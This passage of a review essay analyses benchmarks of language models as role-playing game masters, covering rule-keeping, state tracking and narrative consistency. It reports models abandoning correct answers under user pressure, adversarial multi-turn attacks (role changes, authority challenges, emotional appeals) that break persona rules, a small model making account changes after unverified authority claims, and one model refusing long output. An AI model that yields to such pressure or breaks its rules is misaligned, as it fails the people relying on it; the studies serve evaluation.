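CoC-Seduce can't show whether a model will keep to its rulings over a long game, because each sample contains a single ruling with no earlier play and no chance for the player to object. A model that rules well once may still give in when challenged. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest error rate of the 22 models on CoC-Seduce, but when Basta and colleagues challenged its correct answers to exam questions, it abandoned them in 55 to 97% of conversations, depending on the kind of pressure. Basta and colleagues had switched off its reasoning, while Chen and colleagues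 used the provider's default settings for CoC-Seduce, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Pressure on a role

Other tests pressure a whole persona over several turns. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) used one model to interrogate another for ten turns. The second model played a healthcare assistant, a customer support agent or a financial adviser, each with rules such as never diagnosing a patient or guaranteeing a return. The interrogator could try to change the other model's role, probe its ethics, contradict it, confuse it, challenge its authority or make emotional appeals.

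Using the full range of strategies lowered the overall score by 0.17 to 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with only trying to change the agent's role. The healthcare assistant's score fell the most, from 0.84 to 0.63. Challenges to authority and emotional manipulation were the most damaging strategies for all three models tested (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old).

The agents rarely broke their rules in the first three turns and did so much more often after turn 6. The researchers attribute this to sustained pressure, but the interrogator also favoured easier strategies in the first three turns, so the late failures may partly reflect harder attacks. The scoring is also crude because it searches for key phrases. It treats "you have" as a sign that the healthcare assistant is diagnosing, so a harmless "you have several options" could count against the assistant.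 Even so, the scores for staying in role correlated well with human ratings of 60 turns (0.82).

*RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken roleplay with 310 roles and scripted conversations averaging about 22 turns. The scripts included attempts to undermine the role's identity, knowledge or safety rules. The best of nine setups, which used Qwen3.5-27B to write the replies, met 80% of the criteria for staying in persona, but its first failure came at turn 10.4 on average. Conversations without a failure counted at their full length, so those that did fail usually failed earlier than that. Model size helped here, as the first failure came at turn 6 with a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family.

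Models can also keep to a rule under this kind of pressure. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had seven models act as customer support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Users without valid verification claimed authority, cited sources or repeated their demand. Five of the models never made the change in 960 such conversations each, and they still acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Llama 3.3 was one of the five, though it had given up correct exam answers in at least 96% of conversations. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority.

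The support agents could follow their rule by checking one line of system output that showed whether verification had succeeded. A Keeper has to decide what counts as meaningful risk while the player argues that there is none. Recording "crossing the yard needs a Stealth roll" before the player says anything would give the Keeper a similar line to check, and software could then enforce the roll.

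## RPGBench and D&D Agents, with rules kept in the model or in code

A game master has to keep a record of the game's state. When a bolt hits a character, for example, the character's health drops, and the lower number must carry over to the next turn. A language model can keep this record in its own text, or ordinary code can keep it and let the model request changes.

Early systems relied on the model to apply the rules. AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure that Berlaimont and colleagues list as a forerunner of their game master, has no dice. The game-state tracker that Callison-Burch and colleagues built in 2022 got the full state right only 58% of the time.

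### The model as the engine

*RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well later models run the whole game themselves. Each game consists of state variables and events. A state variable is a number with a starting value and limits, such as a character's skill or trust in the player. An event has a condition for happening, a condition for succeeding, and effects on the variables for success and for failure. The games use no dice, so the current state determines whether an event succeeds, and a program can check the model's answer.

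Five models also wrote the games, each using information from Wikipedia to design one game around each of 100 fictional characters. A program then checked every correctly formatted game by trying each possible event from the opening state and repeating this from every new state it reached, up to ten million states. A game was valid if every event could occur and winning and losing were both possible. Of the 500 attempts, 125 passed. GPT-4o wrote 49 of the valid games. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four, because its games often stalled before reaching any ending, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one, mostly because it refused to generate such long output.

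In the main test, a model receives one of the valid games in full and runs it for ten rounds. Each round, it writes three things:

- an event plan, which lists the events that start or end and whether they succeed
- a narration, which finishes with three actions the player could take
- the new value of every state variable

A simulated player then picks one of the three actions at random. This player never argues, so RPGBench does not test the kind of persuasion that swayed rulings in Call of Cthulhu.

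### Scoring one round

Two automatic measures separate mistakes about what can happen from mistakes in the record:

event condition error rate (ECE) = events that break their conditions / events in the plan

variable update error rate (VUE) = state variables with a wrong new value / all state variables

An event breaks its conditions if it happens when it shouldn't, or if the model reports a success or failure that doesn't match what the game state requires.

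Suppose the game in Odo's fort has five variables, and the model plans three events for one round. First, the player talks to Odo and succeeds. This is correct because Odo's trust is high enough, and his trust rises by 1. Next, the player crosses the yard, which is allowed and uses up a torch but raises the alarm level by 1. Finally, the player starts to search the armoury, although this event requires the armoury to be open. The search hasn't ended, so it hasn't changed any variables yet.

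| Variable | Before | Correct new value | Model's new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odo's trust | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Alarm level | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Torches | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Player's health | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Armoury open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the three events broke its conditions, so the ECE is 33%. The model did not subtract the torch, so one of the five variables is wrong and the VUE is 20%. Yu and colleagues' main score is the share of rounds with no error of either kind, so this round would fail.

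### Lively stories with wrong numbers

The eight models differed far more in their bookkeeping than in anything else the benchmark measured. The last column shows how interesting an LLM judge (GPT-4o) found the narration, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Rounds without errors | ECE | VUE | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 76.5% | 9.4% | 3.4% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 8.8% | 4.7% | 0.50 |
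| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.4% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.7% | 16.5% | 15.3% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.4% | 20.1% | 30.2% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.2% | 16.1% | 28.4% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.7% | 12.6% | 14.8% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | 6.2% | 30.8% | 0.72 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest mistakes about which events could happen but the most in recording their effects, and its record was wrong in almost nine rounds out of ten. These errors were hardly visible in its stories, which the judge rated the most interesting. When the stories mentioned a listed fact about the main character, they matched it 99% of the time.

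The judged scores are much less reliable than the automatic ones, which include the two error rates. People who rated a sample of the games found all eight models about equally interesting (0.80 to 0.86). They disagreed about the characters' personalities, with a correlation of −0.31 between raters.

Even the best model made a mistake in nearly a quarter of its rounds. If errors were independent across rounds, it would complete ten rounds without a mistake in about 7% of games.

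Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in longer games. Its share of error-free rounds was 69.3% over 10 rounds, 67.9% over 15, 67.4% over 20 and 66.8% over 25. Because these are averages over whole games, they understate the decline in later rounds. If the longer games began like the shorter ones, about 65% of rounds 11 to 25 were error-free, with most of the drop coming soon after round 10 and the rate staying roughly level after that. Twenty-five rounds is still short for a campaign, and all eight models are now old.

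The automatic score, like other checks by code, does not evaluate the prose, so it would not detect narration that contradicts the event plan and the numbers.

### Giving the game master functions

Function calling moves the record out of the model's text. The harness gives the model a list of functions and the arguments each one takes. When the model writes a call, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues.

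A year before RPGBench, *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024) compared the two designs directly. It used GPT-4 as the game master for a tabletop game based on the film *Labyrinth*, with simpler rules than D&D. One function rolled dice, and others changed the game state, for example by adding a character to the scene or using an item. In one exchange, a player tried to drink a "Super Speed potion" while carrying only a "Super Strength potion", and the item function rejected the action.

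The researchers wrote 30 short tests, each with a starting state, a piece of dialogue and the correct new state. GPT-4 was right 27% of the time on average when it rewrote the state itself, and 46% when it had functions for changing the state. When it also had the dice function, it was right 42% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 30 tests, but GPT-4 did better with functions in each of three trials.

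They still left more than half of the updates wrong. A function that correctly removes a potion has no effect if the model never calls it. Song and colleagues observed that after a dice roll, GPT-4 sometimes treated the challenge as settled and moved on without updating the state, which may be one reason for missed calls.

The ranking changed when seven people rated transcripts of whole scenes in which GPT-4 played both the game master and the players. The version with only state functions, which had done best on the short tests, got the lowest rating for consistency (3.4 out of 5). It called its functions too often and introduced new developments before the players had dealt with the old ones. The version with both types of function got the highest (4.4). Without a dice function, games could also get stuck in what the researchers call a "dice roll deadlock", with everyone waiting for a roll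 that never came.

Dice rolls clearly belong in code, because a model without a dice function can only write a number that looks like a roll. In TechRadar's *As a human D&D Dungeon Master, AI will never replace me*, a writer who runs games asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to use a strict random number generator for every roll. Both chatbots had a strong grasp of D&D's rules, according to the article, but even a model with perfect knowledge of the rules can make up its rolls.

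### A goblin's turn in D&D Agents

*Setting the DC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies function calling to full D&D fights. (The DC, or difficulty class, is the number a roll has to reach.) In its simulator, called D&D Agents, language models play the game master, the heroes and the monsters, and functions handle movement, attacks, spells, lines of sight and resources.

ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice* describes the routine that the game master follows for each monster. For a goblin archer facing a paladin, with numbers invented here, it might go like this:

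1. The model asks for the current state. The goblin has 7 hit points and an unused action, and the paladin is behind a wall.
2. It moves the goblin to a spot with a better view.
3. It calls the line-of-sight function, which reports that nothing blocks the shot.
4. It calls the attack function. The software rolls 13, adds the goblin's bonus of 4 and compares the total of 17 with the paladin's armour of 16. The arrow hits.
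5. The software rolls 5 points of damage and checks whether the paladin resists arrows. He doesn't, so his hit points fall from 22 to 17.
6. The model checks temporary conditions, such as a spell that may have worn off.
7. It resets the goblin's resources and writes a marker that ends the turn.

The models playing heroes follow a similar routine, but they propose their moves to the game master, who carries them out. They can also send each other tactical messages.

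The researchers ran 27 scenarios based on three fights from a published adventure, *Lost Mine of Phandelver*, with parties of four heroes at low, medium or high power. Fixed random seeds gave every model the same conditions. According to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?*, each episode lasted ten turns. These are combat turns, not exchanges with a player, and each can involve many function calls.

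Zeng and colleagues scored the transcripts and the function calls on six axes:

| Axis | What it measures | How the goblin's turn could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Function usage | Calling the right functions | The model narrates a hit without calling the attack function |
| Parameter fidelity | Giving functions the right information | The attack names the wrong hero |
| Acting quality | Staying in role | The goblin talks like a rules manual |
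| Tactical optimality | Making sensible choices | The goblin walks up to the paladin and puts its bow away |
| State tracking | Remembering the situation | The model forgets that the paladin is wounded |
| Function efficiency | Avoiding needless calls | The model asks for the same hit points three times |

### Errors that grew during a fight

Claude 3.5 Haiku did best on most measures, GPT-4o was close behind, and DeepSeek-V3 was last. An open model with 120 billion parameters could not keep track of which character it was playing and never produced a valid episode. The automated scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.96 to 0.98, so the ranking probably reflects real differences in play. ScienceBlog reports that 1% of Haiku's actions and 4.3% of DeepSeek-V3's contained errors about the state of the game.

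Those rates are averages, and Petrova (2026), in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*, reports that mistakes about health and position increased as the history of a fight grew. Felton (2026), in *Scientists Forced AI Language Models To Play Dungeons & Dragons*, quotes the paper's conclusion that "all LLMs exhibit progressive degradation in long-horizon scenarios". The decline began within ten turns of combat, which is a small part of a campaign.

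Even if error rates stayed constant, only 61% of Haiku's fights and 11% of DeepSeek-V3's would be free of state errors, assuming an illustrative 50 actions per fight.

Some mistakes happened right after the software had returned the correct answer. A model would check whether an attack was valid and then attack even though the result showed it wasn't. Another would look up an enemy's hit points and fail to choose a living target even though the result showed the enemy was dead. The failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues annotated had the same problem.

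The models' roleplay also interfered with their tactics. Paladins made heroic speeches while stepping into the line of fire, and one goblin shrieked "shiny man's gonna bleed!" in the middle of a fight. Haiku adapted its vocabulary to each type of character, whereas DeepSeek-V3 reused the same few voices.

### What code can guarantee

The error rates from RPGBench and D&D Agents can't be compared directly, because RPGBench counts rounds and variables while D&D Agents counts actions. The errors also have different consequences. If the model gets the number of torches wrong in RPGBench, the wrong number carries into the next round. If it gets the paladin's hit points wrong in D&D Agents, the stored value stays the same and the next query returns the correct number.

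Code can therefore guarantee a correct record, provided that all changes go through functions and the functions are correct. It can also refuse illegal changes, but only where the programmer has added a check. For example, an attack function that tests line of sight itself will return an error for a blocked shot, even if the model ignored an earlier warning. If the test is a separate function that the model is supposed to call first, a model that skips it may be able to shoot an arrow through a wall.

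The model still has to choose the function and fill in its details. *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin, 2025) studied this step with two 8-billion-parameter models, which had to predict a player's next action in combat and write it as a command for Avrae, a Discord bot for playing D&D. Changing one sentence in the prompt could change the output greatly. An ordinary instruction-following model was good enough that the task didn't need a reasoning model.

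The model may also have to make a judgement about the story when it chooses a function. The dice function rolls fairly when called, but a persuasive player can talk the model out of calling it, as in CoC-Seduce.

The model must then read the result and narrate it accurately. The attack function may report a miss while the model describes an arrow in the paladin's shoulder. The stored record is still correct, but the player sees only the narration and will reasonably spend the next turn trying to heal the wound. Both versions are now in the context, and a later reply could follow either. To prevent this, the system needs a way to compare the narration with the record, such as a second model or the outside auditor used in NCP-Bench.

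### Choosing from a list of legal moves

*DungeonBench* (Ismayilov, Kara and Oktay, 2026) took more of these decisions away from the model. Its software works out and numbers every legal option, and the model replies with a number. If the reply doesn't match a legal option, the software asks again, and it never carries out an illegal move. The model sees the complete state of the fight and can look up any rule. It controls the heroes, while a conventional program controls the monsters.

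A full list of legal moves can be very long. A spell with a range of 150 feet, for example, could be aimed at any of 61 positions along each of three dimensions, or more than 226,000 points. To avoid listing them all, the software has the model choose one coordinate at a time. For movement, the model chooses a destination first, and then a route only if the possible routes have different consequences, such as passing an enemy who could strike. Even so, some decisions in the tests had more than 1,000 options.

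The benchmark has 20 single fights, each played three times, and five "days" of three to five linked fights, with each day played once. During a day, injuries and spent spells carry over between fights, and the party can take only a limited number of short rests to recover. The model is told at the start which fights are coming.

| Model | Single fights won | Chance of four wins in a row at that rate | Days completed |
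|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 47% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 45% | 2 of 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 72% | 27% | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 68% | 21% | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 21% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | – | 1 of 5 |

Ismayilov and colleagues interpret the low scores on linked days as evidence that models manage resources, rests and objectives badly over several fights. The scores alone don't show this. With four fights per day and the same chance of winning each one, the four models that took both tests would complete about 7 of their 20 days. They completed 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The calculation is rough because the fights in the two tests also differ.

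The records of individual games are better evidence. On one day, a party used its only short rest when one hero had 19 of 33 hit points and another had 30 of 38. After the next fight, the first hero was down to 8. The party finished the day, but three of its four members were at zero hit points. On another day, every model failed with its party still in good health, apparently because none of them identified the objective.

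The models also neglected objectives in single fights. Of the 76 fights they lost, 38 ended with the whole party defeated and 13 with the party badly weakened. In the other 25, the party was essentially unharmed but missed its objective or let the enemy reach one first. More information didn't reliably help. DeepSeek V4 looked up rules more than twice as often per decision as GPT-5.5 but won fewer fights.

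None of these losses involved a broken rule or a false record, because the software made both impossible. But the list contains only moves that the programmers anticipated. Ismayilov and colleagues left out effects that need a game master's judgement, such as uses of the spell Minor Illusion whose value depends on what a creature believes, and the open-ended use of Wish, which lets a player rewrite reality. A player who wants to convince Odo that the captain is calling him from the tower needs a game master who can handle a move that isn't on the list.

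### A mixed design

CriticaLLM, by Berlaimont and colleagues, lets players write whatever they like, subject to its checking model. Code generates the map and limits how far a character can move, and a twenty-sided die settles the outcome of actions in battle. The narrating model also decides what each enemy does, after reasoning about everyone's health.

The software gives the narrator short summaries and the last three phases of play instead of the whole history. Each square of the map can also store a note about earlier events there, which the software adds to the prompt when a player comes near. For example, if someone smashed a chest an hour ago, the prompt can include that when the party returns to it.

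This arrangement kept the story on course better than it kept the narration consistent with the map. All nine experienced players who tried it said it respected the theme, and eight found the story coherent or fairly coherent. But six reported some mismatch between the narration and the map, and eight saw strange behaviour. Six also felt their choices had little or no effect on the story. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute the weak response to players' intentions to the short prompts, which contain mostly recent events. They also see a conflict between protecting the original plot and letting players change it.

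## NCP-Bench and the story that must survive its player

Researchers who study interactive stories call the conflict between an author's plot and a player's freedom the narrative paradox. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (2026) illustrates it with a game based on Little Red Riding Hood, in which the player is the hunter. In the plot's one key stage, the wolf has swallowed Little Red Riding Hood or her grandmother, and the hunter kills it in time to save her. If the player shoots the wolf before it has swallowed anyone, the game master can make the shot miss, which protects the plot, or let the wolf die, which respects the player's choice but skips the rescue.

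In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on narrative commitment preservation (NCP), which means responding to whatever the player does while keeping established facts true and reaching the plot points that the author requires. Their benchmark, NCP-Bench, contains 100 games based on film synopses. A summary of the paper gives the example of a story in which a guard has the only key. The player might steal the key, break down the door or lie about already having the key. A good narrator responds to all of these, but if the player lies, the guard still has the key.

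### Facts, plot steps and commitments

In each game, the player plays one character from the film, such as Tony Stark in *Iron Man*. Language models drafted a specification of each story from its synopsis, and human experts reviewed every one. Each specification contains a fact ledger, a reference plot and a set of commitments.

The fact ledger lists what is true at the start, as far as the player's character knows. In *Iron Man*, Stark is at a demonstration site in Afghanistan, has no electromagnet in his chest and has not started building any armour. Facts about what hasn't happened yet help an auditor notice when something appears too early. Ledgers start with about 17 facts on average.

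The reference plot is an ordered list of important steps, about 15 per film. Each step has a trigger, which is an event the player can observe, and a lasting change that results from it.

The commitments are rules about how the story may develop, about 12 per film. They come in three types:

| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Something stays true during part of the story | The terrorists don't find out about Stark's armour until a set point in the plot |
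| Ordering | One event happens before another | Stark does forced labour in the workshop before he secretly builds the armour |
| Achievement | Something must happen for the game to succeed | The player obtains the evidence (from a different story) |

The ledger changes as the story goes on, while the commitments stay the same.

### One turn of the game

Gemini 2.5 Flash plays a difficult player, who might accuse a character without evidence, rush ahead in the plot or try something absurd. It sees only the conversation, so it has no access to hidden facts or future plot steps. After the player's message, each turn has five stages:

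1. The narrator, which is the model being tested, receives the message along with the current ledger, the commitments and the current plot step. It replies in up to 150 words.
2. An auditor, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, looks for three kinds of conflict in the reply. A fact conflict contradicts the ledger or something the narrator has already shown. A commitment conflict breaks one of the rules. A player-input conflict ignores what the player tried to do. The narrator may block an action, but the story has to explain why it failed.
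3. If the auditor finds a conflict, a second check with a higher standard of evidence decides whether to confirm it. A confirmed conflict ends the game.
4. Otherwise, the auditor adds new lasting facts to the ledger and marks outdated ones as no longer true.
5. The plot advances if the trigger and the lasting change of the current step have both happened. The auditor also records which commitments the story has met.

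The game succeeds when the story has met every achievement commitment. If that doesn't happen, it stops after 100 turns.

Suppose the player has Stark put on his armour and fly away from the desert on the first turn. If the narrator describes the take-off, the reply contradicts the ledger, because the armour doesn't exist yet. It also breaks the ordering rule, because Stark hasn't been captured or put to work. The game would end after one turn. A better reply might have Stark reach for a switch that isn't there while the soldiers stare. This responds to the player's action without changing the facts or the plot.

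### How long the stories lasted

With GPT-5.2 as narrator, 42 of the 100 stories had no conflicts after 20 turns. An earlier abstract of *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* gave 40%, but with only 100 stories, the 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 52%, so the difference hardly matters. Across all six models, 21 of the 600 runs (3.5%) lasted 100 turns without a conflict, and most of those hadn't met all their commitments. Fewer than ten runs reached every required goal.

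The table shows how many runs had each kind of conflict. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because one reply can contain several kinds. Plot progress is the average share of the reference plot that a story had covered when it ended. The last column is plot progress divided by the average number of turns.

| Model | Average turns | Fact conflicts | Commitment conflicts | Player-input conflicts | Plot progress | Progress per turn (points) |
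|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 9.9% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% | 10.6% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% | 13.2% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% | 15.4% | 0.97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% | 12.1% | 1.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% | 10.3% | 3.56 |

Fact conflicts were the most common kind for every model. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of runs in which it ignored the player, but its long runs gave it more opportunities to do so. Per turn, only GPT-4o mini ignored the player less often than GPT-5.2 did.

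Ma and colleagues describe four common failures, and the most frequent is plain contradiction. In a game based on *Alien*, the ledger listed Dallas as being on the bridge, but the narrator then put him in a doorway and wrote "He's not on the bridge", without explaining how he got there. One sentence about footsteps in the corridor would have made the change legitimate.

A narrator can also reveal something too early. In the *Toy Story* game, it mentioned that there was no sign of Buzz Lightyear when Woody had not yet heard of him. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, it used Indiana Jones's famous line about snakes well before the plot step that reveals his fear of them. That line was probably in the model's training data, so stories absent from that data might produce fewer spoilers.

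Other narrators changed the game world to cancel an inconvenient action. When a player in the *Casino Royale* game pointed out two suspects to security, the narrator made both vanish, one "as if she were never there". In the last type of failure, the narrator ignores what the player did. In *From Russia with Love*, a player sent a message saying he was entering a hangar, but the narrator wrote that he deleted it without sending it.

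### Slow stories last longer

If the risk of a conflict were the same on every turn, 42% survival at turn 20 would imply a risk of 1 − 0.42^(1/20), or about 4.2% per turn. The average run would then last about 23 turns, allowing for the 100-turn limit. GPT-5.2's runs lasted 32.9 turns on average. A constant risk of about 2.9% per turn would produce that average, but it would leave 56% of the stories intact at turn 20 rather than 42%.

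The risk must therefore have been higher early than later. If it was a steady 4.2% per turn up to turn 20, the stories that got that far lasted about 46 more turns on average, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.5% per turn after that.

This could happen because some films are harder and drop out early, as in the earlier example of quiet and difficult sessions. The risk could also fall within each story, for example if the narrator settles into a scene where little happens. Each model played each film only once, so we can't tell from the survival curve which explanation is right.

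The plot scores suggest that settling in is at least part of the answer. GPT-5.2 advanced by about 0.3 percentage points per turn and DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 1.0. Even these figures overstate GPT-5.2's progress, because the opening step seems to count. In *Iron Man*, for example, models that failed on turn 2 still scored at least 1 out of 13 steps. The opening is worth roughly 7 points in an average plot of about 15 steps. Without it, GPT-5.2 gained about 3 points in 33 turns, less than half a plot step, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 8 points in half as many turns.

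The more turns a model averaged, the less progress it made per turn. This held across all six models, even after subtracting the opening step. Six models are too few to prove that moving slowly causes a story to survive, but it is plausible, because a narrator who keeps Odo and the player talking in the yard has few new facts to get wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 covered the most plot before the first conflict, and GPT-5.2 covered the least.

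GPT-5.2 was slow to advance the plot even though its prompt told the narrator that advancing the current plot step was its highest priority, above doing what the player asked. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar tendency in stories without a player, where characters mostly ended up waiting.

At these speeds, no model could have finished many plots. A whole plot would take about 100 turns at DeepSeek-V3.2's pace and more than 300 at GPT-5.2's, three times the limit. So few stories were completed because of the slow narration as well as the conflicts.

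In a pilot study, a human narrator ran the *Iron Man* game twice against the adversarial player. When aiming to finish the story, the narrator got through all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict. In the other session, the aim was to survive, and the story lasted all 100 turns but reached only 5 steps. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns in the same game without getting past the first step. This is only one film, but it shows that a person can finish the story quickly and consistently, and that even a human moves more slowly when survival is the goal.

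Software can also control when the story moves on. In *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026) convert the player's message and each prewritten scene into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then score their similarity from −1 to 1. If the best match scores 0.70 or more, the game moves to that scene. Between 0.40 and 0.70, a model writes a new scene, and below 0.40 the player keeps exploring the current one. The researchers report that in tests with 12 people, this approach made stories more coherent while preserving the players' influence.

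However, a score for similarity of meaning can't show whether a statement is true. "I take the key from the guard" and "I already took the key from the guard" would probably get almost the same score, though the second may be a lie.

### How far to trust the auditor

Since a language model decides when each story ends, its mistakes affect every result. Ma and colleagues tried three different auditors on games narrated by GPT-4o mini:

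| Auditor | Fact conflicts | Commitment conflicts | Player-input conflicts | Runs without a conflict | Plot progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60% | 26% | 13% | 5% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 32% | 11% | 5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 41% | 15% | 0% | 7.7% |

All three auditors found a fact conflict in most runs. Their results differed more on commitments, and GPT-5.4 mini recorded twice as much plot progress as GPT-5.2. The exact pace of each story is therefore uncertain. The differences between the six models in the main comparison are more reliable, because Gemini 2.5 Flash audited all of them.

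Ma and colleagues also report correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between auditors. Correlating the summary figures in the table gives similar values, because any two auditors that found many fact conflicts and few ignored actions would agree closely on those figures. Such correlations don't show that the auditors flagged the same replies.

Human experts then reviewed 100 of the final results for GPT-4o mini. They disputed only four, all fact conflicts where it was debatable whether the story had explained a change. This is good evidence that the auditor raises few false alarms. It is weaker evidence about contradictions the auditor missed, and the second check doesn't help find those because it runs only on conflicts the auditor has already found. When GPT-5.2 was the auditor, it found a conflict in every run, so the usual auditor may be too lenient and the published survival rates slightly too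 high.

### A cooperative player and a better memory

Because most players don't try to break the game, Ma and colleagues replaced the adversarial player with a cooperative one who stays in character and follows the story. They also tested HiAgent, a memory system, with the adversarial player. Both tests used GPT-4o mini as narrator and GPT-5.4 mini as auditor.

*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a system for agents that carry out tasks with many steps. The model sets a subgoal and keeps all the details in its context while working on it. When it finishes, a short summary replaces the details, which the model can retrieve if it needs them. On five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, mixing cocktails and playing text adventures, HiAgent raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 21% to 42%.

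The table below gives the share of runs with each kind of conflict and, in brackets, the number of such runs per 100 turns played. The second figure matters because longer runs have more chances for a conflict to occur.

| Player and memory | Average turns | Fact conflicts | Commitment conflicts | Player-input conflicts | Runs without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no added memory | 22.2 | 60% (2.7) | 26% (1.2) | 13% (0.6) | 5% |
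| Adversarial, HiAgent | 30.1 | 59% (2.0) | 4% (0.1) | 38% (1.3) | 3% |
| Cooperative, no added memory | 46.1 | 56% (1.2) | 9% (0.2) | 18% (0.4) | 19% |

With a cooperative player, the stories lasted more than twice as long, but 81 of 100 still ended in a conflict. Ma and colleagues conclude that the task is hard whatever the player's intentions. That is true over 100 turns, but the percentage of runs with a conflict understates how much the player matters. The share of runs with a fact conflict fell only from 60% to 56%, while the rate of fact conflicts per turn fell by more than half.

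By the same calculation, the narrator ignored a cooperative player about a third less often per turn, which reverses one of the paper's findings. The paper reports that ignored actions rose from 13% to 18%, and suggests this happened because a cooperative player gives the narrator more to acknowledge.

None of the 19 cooperative runs without a conflict reached all the required goals, while two of the five such adversarial runs did. The cooperative stories also covered less plot per turn (0.47 points against 0.75), so their slower pace may explain some of the improvement in survival.

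HiAgent nearly eliminated commitment conflicts, which suggests that dividing the story into subgoals helps a narrator keep track of what has to happen. But the narrator ignored the player about twice as often per turn. Ma and colleagues think HiAgent's summaries turn specific player actions into vague descriptions, so the narrator loses information about what the player wants.

That would explain why a narrator forgot something the player did ten turns ago. It explains less well why a narrator would ignore the message it has just received, because HiAgent keeps the details of the current subgoal in full. The subgoals themselves may instead cause the problem. A narrator that has decided to get the player to the tower may treat the player's sudden interest in Odo's captain as a distraction. Hu and colleagues tested HiAgent on five tasks, none of which involved another person whose wishes could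 change halfway through. Testing HiAgent with subgoals but without summaries would show which explanation is right.

### Newer models

All six narrators date from early 2026 or before. The closest results for newer models come from *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark, WSE-bench, also follows stories until their first contradiction. It has 42 starting situations, set in a Chinese city in the year 1100, a simulated small town and seven classic plays such as *Hamlet*. Each story runs for up to 20 steps. At each step, the narrator offers three options and the software picks one using a fixed random sequence.

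The consistency score is the average height of the survival curve over those 20 steps, multiplied by 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.0. If its risk of contradiction was the same at every step, it made about one contradiction per 1,000 steps, and 98% of its stories were intact at the end. GPT-5.2 had about 12 fact conflicts per 1,000 turns on NCP-Bench.

Newer models are probably much better at this, but the two figures don't show by how much. The player in WSE-bench can't lie about having a key or try anything the narrator didn't offer. The benchmark also has no plot to protect and doesn't penalise a narrator for ignoring the player. A fair comparison would require testing GPT-5.6 Sol against the adversarial player in NCP-Bench.

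The judges' majority verdicts matched human labels in about 86% of cases. Worlds based on published plays had no more contradictions than the others, even though the models may have known the original plots. This suggests that knowing a film's plot wouldn't by itself make a narrator contradict the story more often, though it could still lead to spoilers.

The WSE-bench results show no sign that the risk of contradiction falls as a story goes on. Among the six newest models, 56% of first contradictions came after step 10, even though fewer stories were left by then.

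Chen, Li and colleagues also scored each story for richness, which measures how often and how widely events, relationships and the world develop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average richness (68.0 out of 100) but was less consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving each character its own model call raised richness by 14.6 points on average across the six newest models and lowered consistency by 2.7. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, the same change raised richness by 14.0 points with no measurable loss of consistency, at least over 20 steps.

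### Why the narrators fail

Ma and colleagues offer three explanations for their results. They argue that language models lack a mechanism for tracking state, so the models have to work out the current world from the conversation on every turn. They also argue that training models to predict the next word doesn't penalise contradictions that read well, and that models tend to go along with what a player claims.

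The first explanation is doubtful because the narrators had the ledger, an up-to-date list of facts, in their prompt. A narrator that lost track of Dallas could have looked up where he was. Some details may have existed only in the conversation, because the auditor had instructions to leave doubtful facts out of the ledger. But in the *Alien* game, the narrator contradicted a fact that was in the ledger. This looks more like a failure to use information than a failure to store it.

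WSE-bench had similar results. In half of its setups, a model kept a structured record of characters, relationships and facts alongside the complete history of the story. For the newest models, this changed the consistency score by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 2.0. Keeping the record also cut stories short, because the game stopped whenever the model failed to produce a valid update. A record may still be useful when the history no longer fits in the context window, but these experiments didn't test that.

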